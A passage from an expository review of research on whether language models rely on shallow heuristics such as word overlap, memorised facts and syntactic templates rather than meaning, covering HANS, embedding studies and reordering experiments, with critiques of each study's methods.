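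Yuan's conclusion covers six kinds of shortcut. Three come from HANS, and the others concern added negations, the position of irrelevant text and an archaic writing style. On the HANS pairs alone, step-by-step reasoning without examples barely changed GPT-4's average, raised Mistral's by about seven points and lowered Gemini-Pro's by about four. When the prompt had three examples, adding reasoning to them helped the models that had almost stopped rejecting hypotheses. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average rose from 59% to 69%, and Llama 2 Chat's from 51% to 64%. Gemini-Pro and Mistral did worse with the added reasoning.

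The studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Reasoning made some models less prone to answering *entailment* to everything, but it didn't reliably help a model that already distinguished the pairs.

In one answer, Gemini-Pro's written reasoning followed the subsequence heuristic without checking it. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended the bankers, Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis restated the premise and that the two sentences were syntactically identical, then answered *entailment*.

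Neither study tested models trained to reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to such models.

### Examples that fit two rules

Mueller and colleagues also tested in-context learning on tasks other than NLI, using examples that fit both a syntactic rule and a simpler rule based on word position. In one task, the model turns a statement into a question, so "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" From such examples, the model could learn to move either the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.

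The test sentences show whether a model forms questions using syntax or word position. In "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the first auxiliary, "have", belongs to the clause describing the zebras. A model that uses syntax starts its question with "Haven't", while one that uses position starts with "Have".

Nearly all the models did well on new sentences that fit both rules, but their performance varied widely on sentences where the rules gave different answers. Size didn't explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, beat Llama 2 with 70 billion, and code-davinci-002 beat the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. CodeLlama and code-davinci-002 had both trained on a large amount of computer code. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the nested structures in code may lead models to rely on hierarchy in language too. However, CodeLlama had also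 trained on more text and on worked demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code.

On HANS, most of this advantage disappeared. CodeLlama got 69% of the non-entailed pairs right and Llama 2 got 68%. A model can use a syntactic rule to rearrange a sentence and still rely on shared words to classify an inference. Similarly, BERT can match verbs to their subjects and still label a non-entailed hypothesis as entailed.

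### Answers from memory

Prompted models have shortcuts that HANS can't detect. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes *attestation bias*, a model's tendency to answer from memorized information about the hypothesis. In an invented example, the premise is "Shakespeare read Hamlet" and the hypothesis is "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet". The hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the premise, yet a model with this bias would answer *entailment*. The study found that such memorized information changed the answers of models from three major families.

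It also found a *relative frequency bias*. A specific word such as "sprint" entails a more general one such as "run", and general words tend to be more common, so a model can often predict the direction of an entailment by checking whether the hypothesis uses the more common word. The same rule would wrongly predict that "She sprinted home" entails "She drove home".

Attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI because neither depends on the premise. The study suggests, speculatively, that some earlier hypothesis-only classifiers may have benefited from this bias. HANS rules it out by design, because its sentences describe unnamed people, such as "the lawyer" and "the actor", and training text can't show whether they are true. Its hypotheses also reuse the premise's words, so word frequency differs little between the two. A model could therefore do well on HANS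 and still ignore the premise when the hypothesis is about something famous.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, studied a similar question by asking 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 logical arguments followed from their premises. One valid argument has the premises "All mammals walk" and "Whales are mammals" and the implausible conclusion "Whales walk". Twelve models did better when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 points across all 14 models but was under two points in the strongest.

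The larger gaps may overstate the role of belief. Half the arguments used invented words such as "blargs", and the study grouped their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. By its published counts, a model that called every argument invalid would get 78% of the agreeing cases and 26% of the conflicting ones right. That 52-point gap would exceed the largest in the study, 46.9 points, without belief playing any part. The small gaps in the strongest models are more convincing, since a model that judged nearly every argument correctly could not be much influenced by either belief or a tendency to answer "invalid".

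*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) focuses more on syntax. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 on inferences that people find trivial, and on versions that embed the premise in a larger sentence that may change what follows from it. All the models did far worse than people, and none responded correctly to the surrounding context. HANS's constituent pairs also require models to account for that context. Yuan's scores a year later suggest partial progress, since GPT-4 rejected 80% of the non-entailed constituent pairs without examples and 92% with three.

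### Shared words in embeddings

Many applications turn each sentence into a vector, its *embedding*, and treat nearby vectors as similar in meaning, rather than asking a language model to compare two sentences. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whether shared words distort the distances between these vectors.

They used sets of three texts, an original *a*, a paraphrase *p* and a distractor *d* that shares many of *a*'s words but means something else. A simple invented set would be "The lawyer saw the actor", "The attorney spotted the performer" and "The actor saw the lawyer". A layer of the model succeeds if

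distance(*a*, *p*) < min{distance(*a*, *d*), distance(*p*, *d*)},

so the paraphrases must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Averaging fixed word vectors would fail on the invented set, because the original and the distractor contain the same words and would get identical averages. A model has to change the vectors according to context to do better.

The later layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 did better than the earlier ones, but the effect of shared words never disappeared. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the later layers. Models trained specifically to produce embeddings were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation, including who was the subject and the object.

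That last result concerns distances between vectors rather than a model's answers, so it isn't proof of syntactic blindness, though it looks like it. Two vectors can lie close together and still differ in a way that later computation can use, just as a probe can find the subject in a vector that mostly reflects which words are present. A model answering an NLI prompt also doesn't have to compress each sentence into one vector before comparing them. The experiment shows a risk for search and document matching, but it can't show that the same models would wrongly infer that the actor saw the lawyer.

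### Changes in structure that keep the meaning

A model that ignored word order completely would do well on tests that change the structure but keep the meaning the same. Recent studies of such changes therefore measure something different from HANS, and none of those described here uses NLI.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on benchmark questions rewritten either with synonyms or with different syntax, for example by changing active sentences to passive. Synonyms changed Mistral-Large's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by 9.4 points, compared with 2.0 points for changes in syntax.

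Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reordering*, found larger effects in Hindi and Malayalam, where word order is freer than in English. They divided school-level maths problems into groups of words that belong together, then shuffled the groups within each sentence. Six models attempted both versions. With step-by-step prompting and no examples, four of them scored as follows in Hindi.

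| Model | Original order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6% | 25.4% |

In many of the errors, the models attached a number to the wrong person or thing. So they were using word order to work out who had what, and they made mistakes when the order was unfamiliar. A bag-of-words model would have given the same answer in both columns.

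The drop reflects a weakness in the models only to the extent that the reordered problems stayed clear. Nhayakkat and colleagues checked this with another language model's ratings and with embedding similarity. The similarity check is weak because, as Rizwan's group notes, texts that share words tend to get high scores. In Malayalam, one embedding model gave the careful reorderings a similarity of 99.6% to the originals and completely random ones 99.1%. Testing how well native speakers solve the same problems would be a better check.

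### When the pattern overrides the meaning

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the opposite of syntactic blindness, where a model relies on a sentence's pattern over the meaning of its words. They call this pattern a *syntactic template*, a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun. If geography questions usually follow one template in training, a model may treat that template as a sign that the answer is a place. In their illustration, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

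The main experiment used OLMo-2, an open model in three sizes, fine-tuned on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or an artist's genre, and each relation had its own deliberately vague template. The template for countries, for instance, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". At test time, the model had to complete a fact either in its usual template or in one from a different subject area.

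The table shows accuracy for the instruction-tuned models, with the usual template first and the borrowed one second.

| Wording of the test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
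| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Borrowing a template cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points when the rest of the wording matched training, and the largest model lost the most. In the usual template, replacing key words with their antonyms made almost no difference. The models completed the fact whether the sentence asserted a connection or denied one.

Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override semantics. The row with random words complicates this conclusion, because accuracy still collapses even though those sentences keep the whole sequence of parts of speech. The models must have relied partly on familiar words as well as the grammatical pattern. The vague wording also gave them few other clues. The data average about two facts per subject, so for many subjects the template may have been the best clue to which fact to give. BERT did something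 similar when McCoy's group trained it on passives that all had the same label.

The effect was weaker in models that hadn't trained on the artificial facts. Shaib and colleagues tested some on E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, by putting its pairs into instruction templates from other subject areas. With synonyms in the instructions, OLMo-2-7B fell from 61% to 46%, while Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, fell only from 84% to 81%. The templates are part of the instructions, not the premise and hypothesis. Even OLMo's drop therefore shows sensitivity to how the question is worded, and gives little evidence about whether the model can tell who did what in the sentences.
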